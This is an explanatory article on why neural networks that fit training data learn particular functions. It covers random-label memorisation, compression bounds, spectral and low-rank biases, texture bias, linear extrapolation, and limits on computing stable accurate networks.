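Ordinary end-to-end training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error of the final output. In the method that Ren and colleagues analyse, each layer is compared directly with the target, and training finishes one layer before it starts the next. The layers also multiply features by design, whereas an ordinary network has to learn to multiply. The algorithm then discards useless and duplicate products. In end-to-end training, early layers can keep changing while later layers are learning from them, and duplicate features can use up the available width. Ren and colleagues leave the extension to end-to-end training and more standard architectures as an open problem.

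## Why does a network that could represent the right function often learn another?

A network can fit every training example and still compute the wrong function, because many functions agree on those examples and differ elsewhere. The architecture, the initial weights and gradient descent determine which of these functions the network learns. The learned function tends to vary slowly, rely on easy cues and combine few independent patterns. The functions behind real data often have these properties, so the learned function usually works well, but it can be badly wrong when the easiest way to fit the examples is not the right one.

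### One training set, many functions

Hornik and colleagues had proved that one hidden layer of n units can fit any n distinct examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a ReLU network can do this with only 2n + d parameters, where d is the number of inputs. The network's weights first reduce each example to a different number. The network can then join the required outputs with line segments, using one ReLU unit per example.

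CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. If no two images are identical, a network with 123,072 parameters, two for each image and one for each of the 3,072 numbers, can label every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had about 10 to 14 times as many parameters. Nothing in the training data distinguishes a function that mislabels every test image from one that labels both sets correctly.

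### Networks that memorised random labels

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training could memorise in this way. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and left the training procedure unchanged:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
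| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Training on random labels took only a few times longer than training on the true labels. The networks could also fit images of pure noise, and a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels on ImageNet.

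These results rule out any explanation of generalisation that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples. All three were the same in both runs, yet Inception's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 14 points with true labels and by 90 with random ones. Any upper limit on the gap that doesn't depend on the labels must be at least 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

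Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of a model's flexibility, fails for this reason. It is the average, over random signs sᵢ = ±1, of

max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ h(xᵢ)

where h ranges over the functions that the network can compute. If the network can match any signs, the complexity is about 1 and the resulting guarantee is empty.

Explicit regularisation, the measures an engineer adds to prevent overfitting, explains only a little. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent. The difference in accuracy between Inception and the network with three hidden layers was ten times as large as this gain.

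Even if training favours simple functions, it can still learn a complicated one that the network can represent when the data require it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could reach only simple functions, random labels would have caused many training errors, which they did not.

### What ordinary theory already explains

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such a flexible tendency is neither new nor special to neural networks. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that rises with the power of x:

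loss = error on the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the lowest penalty is a straight line. If they are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to fit the noise. A Gaussian process, a much older method, also fits CIFAR-10 perfectly when some labels are wrong and still does reasonably well on new images.

Decades-old theory covers this behaviour. Suppose a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, in a format chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

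error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If a network makes no errors on 50,000 training images and compresses to a file of 4,000 bits, the bound guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that its error on new images is below 16.7 per cent. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, because it must store the labels. Its bound is 107 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound distinguishes the two cases Zhang and colleagues compared. Wilson cites an actual guarantee of 16.6 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters.

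The bound explains why a compressible network generalises, but not why training produces one. Wilson suggests that compressible solutions fill more of the space of possible weights, and cites experiments in which drawing weights at random until some fitted the data worked about as well as gradient descent. It is not known why larger models seem to compress better. The bound also applies only when new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

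### Slow variation before fast

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves, which ranged from 5 to 50 cycles between 0 and 1 in steps of 5. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias.

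The usual explanation applies to very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly as the weights change. The error then splits into patterns that each shrink exponentially at their own rate, and *Spectral methods* (2026) reviews evidence that fast-varying patterns shrink slowest. For shallow, very wide networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that learning a wave of frequency k takes time proportional to k². By that rule, when training has removed 99 per cent of the error at frequency 5, it has removed 68 per cent at frequency 10 and less than 5 per cent at frequency 50.

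Learning slow variation first helps when the fast variation is noise. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the correct answers for the MNIST digits. Slow waves made the best result on clean validation data much worse, but fast ones barely affected it. With fast waves, the network learned the digits before the noise, so stopping training at the right moment gave a good classifier.

However, a good classifier is not smooth everywhere. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found that changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to make the learned function vary more slowly near the examples of each class but faster overall.

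Spectral bias does harm when the correct function varies quickly, as the solutions to many equations in physics do. According to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), networks still have serious difficulty with solutions that contain a wide range of frequencies. Conventional iterative solvers, by contrast, tend to remove fast-varying errors first.

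### How depth favours low rank

A matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. Its rank is the number of patterns with nonzero strength. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries, but 975 numbers determine them all, so it may be possible to fill in missing entries from a small sample. Predicting film ratings is a common use.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, used this task to isolate the effect of depth on what training selects. Their networks were products of two, three or four 100 × 100 matrices with no activation function:

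W = W_N · … · W₂ · W₁

Such networks can all represent the same matrices, whatever their depth. Yet when few entries were known, networks of depth three and four recovered the missing ones much more accurately than networks of depth two. With many known entries, all three depths did well.

The mechanism is easiest to see when each layer is a single number a, so that w = aᴺ. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, the derivative for each layer is g·aᴺ⁻¹. A step of size ε moves each layer by −ε·g·aᴺ⁻¹, and together these moves change w by about

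−ε·g·N·a^(2N−2) = −ε·g·N·w^(2−2/N)

Arora and colleagues proved that the singular values of full matrices follow the same rule. Large values therefore change faster than small ones, and more so in deeper networks:

| Layers N | Exponent 2 − 2/N | Speed of a singular value of 1, relative to one of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 464 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 10,000 |

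When training starts from small weights, a few patterns grow until they fit the data while the rest stay near zero. A pattern's growth rate depends on its current size raised to an exponent that increases with depth but never exceeds 2, so each further layer changes the exponent less. In a closer comparison, depths three and four gave indistinguishable results. Smaller initial weights also brought the results at depth two closer to those at depth three, so the outcome depends on the size of the initial weights as well as the number of layers.

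In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2021), Huh, Mobahi and colleagues found a similar bias in networks with activation functions. According to *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), they conjecture that the bias arises because a larger share of a deeper network's possible weight settings produce low-rank internal representations. Huh and colleagues also found that inserting extra linear layers into ordinary networks improved generalisation on CIFAR and ImageNet, although the networks could represent no more functions than before.

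The bias can also favour a worse solution. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studied a simplified model of a deep classifier with 16 classes. As the number of layers grew, the effective rank of its outputs fell from 15 to 4, the smallest number of yes-or-no features that can distinguish 16 classes. With ten classes, training often ended in a low-rank solution even though another solution separated the classes by a clearly larger margin.

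It is still unclear how much this bias contributes to the success of deep networks. Poggio and colleagues instead explain generalisation in classification by a hidden control on the size of the weights. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) gives a matrix problem in which training drives every such measure of size towards infinity while the rank falls, so size cannot be the whole explanation there. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, notes that none of the results it covers support the claim that depth improves generalisation.

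### Easy cues and texture

When two cues predict the same label, a network may learn only the easier one. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, where either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied entirely on the digit. When the researchers randomised the digit, accuracy fell to chance, although the class could still be identified from the photograph.

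The usual loss for classification helps to explain this. The size of its derivative with respect to the network's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, this is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once the easy cue has brought p to 0.999, it is 0.001, so the signal for learning the harder cue is 500 times weaker. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) notes that most earlier work credited this kind of simplicity with good generalisation, whereas Shah's team showed that it can worsen results on data unlike the training data.

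Image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed them to four networks and to human volunteers. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

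| Viewer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet (8 layers) | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (22 layers) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 (50 layers) | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 (16 layers) | 17.2% |

Depth did not cure the problem. AlexNet, the shallowest network, followed shape most often, and a 152-layer ResNet gave results similar to the others.

The networks were capable of using shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. It followed shape in 81 per cent of its answers. Learning shape had been of little use on the original training data. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right category in its five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

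It was therefore impossible to tell from a good ImageNet score which cue a network used. The standard ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9 per cent on ordinary photographs and 16.4 per cent on repainted ones. Training on both kinds and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone raised accuracy on ordinary photographs to 93.3 per cent, so a network could learn shape without losing accuracy.

Larger models trained on more data classify by shape much more often. In 2023, Google's ViT-22B, trained on about four billion images, did so in 87 per cent of cases. It differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and data, so the result does not show which of these helped most. In work published in 2025, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested models that combine vision with language. They could move the share of shape answers from 49 to 72 per cent by changing only the wording of the question. None of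 the models reached the human level.

### Straight lines outside the training range

Like the hand-built network for x², a trained ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its last hinge. If it fits x² almost perfectly between −1 and 1 and has no hinges beyond 1, that line is close to 2x − 1. At x = 3, the network gives about 5 instead of 9. The error is about (x − 1)², so it keeps growing as x increases.

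Adding the single unit 2·ReLU(x − 1) would give the network the right answer at 3, because it adds 4 there and changes nothing between −1 and 1. But this unit outputs zero on every training example, so the gradient for its weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't push the network toward it. More examples between −1 and 1 would only bring the slope closer to 2. Examples up to 3 would correct the answer there, but the network would then continue in a straight line beyond 3.

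Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found this behaviour in trained ReLU networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, a straight line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs along any direction from the origin. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the slope approaches a constant, with an error proportional to 1/distance.

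A network can fail to learn even a linear function if its training examples leave out some directions. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer learns a linear function everywhere if its many training examples cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, the error was much larger when one input never varied or some inputs always had the same sign. Photographs in which camels appear only in deserts have a similar gap, because the camel and the background never vary separately.

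Building the right nonlinearity into the network can solve the problem, but extra depth may undo this. With x² as the activation function, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic target well, but four-layer networks did not. A two-layer network is then always a polynomial of degree two, while a four-layer one can have degree eight. Some polynomials of degree eight stay between −1 and 1 throughout the training range and reach 665,857 at x = 3. An error of 0.00001, too small to notice in training, can therefore grow to almost 7.

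Finding shortest paths is a more practical case. Each step adds the length of a link to a known distance and takes the minimum over the possible routes. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Networks with suitable nonlinearities built in predicted well on graphs larger than those they were trained on.

### Networks that exist but no algorithm can compute

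For some problems, no training method can find an accurate network, even though one exists. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved this in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* for problems with fewer measurements than unknowns, as in fast medical scans.

For example, suppose we have one measurement, y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with a₁ and a₂ positive, and want the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|. Minimising this sum is a common way to favour answers with few non-zero values. The solution is (y/a₁, 0) if a₁ is larger and (0, y/a₂) if a₂ is larger. A tiny network can compute either solution exactly.

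To build the right network, an algorithm must determine which of the two constants is larger, but it can read only finitely many digits of each. If both constants begin 1.000… up to where it stops reading, the unread digits could make either one larger. For y = 1, the two possible answers are then close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are about 1.4 apart, so any output is at least about 0.7 away from one of them.

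Colbrook and colleagues proved a much more precise result. For every whole number K of at least 3, there is a class of problems with these properties, although the standard measures of sensitivity are small and an accurate network exists for every problem:

- No algorithm can produce networks accurate to K digits for the whole class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half.
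- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but it may need any number of training examples.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a fixed number of examples, which can be as low as one.

In *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook reports an experiment with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training examples. For classes with K = 1, 3 and 6, the trained networks missed the solution by 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003, each three times the error allowed for K digits. Tripling the number of binary digits in the inputs made no difference.

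The theorem's practical importance depends on K, because an error of 0.3 could ruin an answer while one of 0.000003 would rarely matter. The classes are worst cases, and the theorem does not show that ordinary image recognition contains them. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related result for many simple classification problems. Accurate and stable networks exist for these problems, but training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture gives one that is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that tiny changes to the input can change its answer.

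In other cases, the problem itself causes the failure. If two very different images produce almost the same measurements, any method that recovers both must be unstable. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (2026) proves that networks can reach arbitrarily high accuracy only if restricting the possible answers removes this ambiguity.

Under conditions that are typical of magnetic resonance imaging, Colbrook's team gave an algorithm that does compute accurate and stable networks. Their error is at most a constant times

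δ + e⁻ⁿ

where δ covers measurement noise and the image's departure from the assumed structure, and the number of layers is proportional to n. Added layers therefore reduce the error exponentially until it reaches the level set by δ. Stability without such a guarantee of accuracy is worth less. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a network trained on pictures of ellipses that was quite stable but almost entirely erased a detail unlike anything in its training set.
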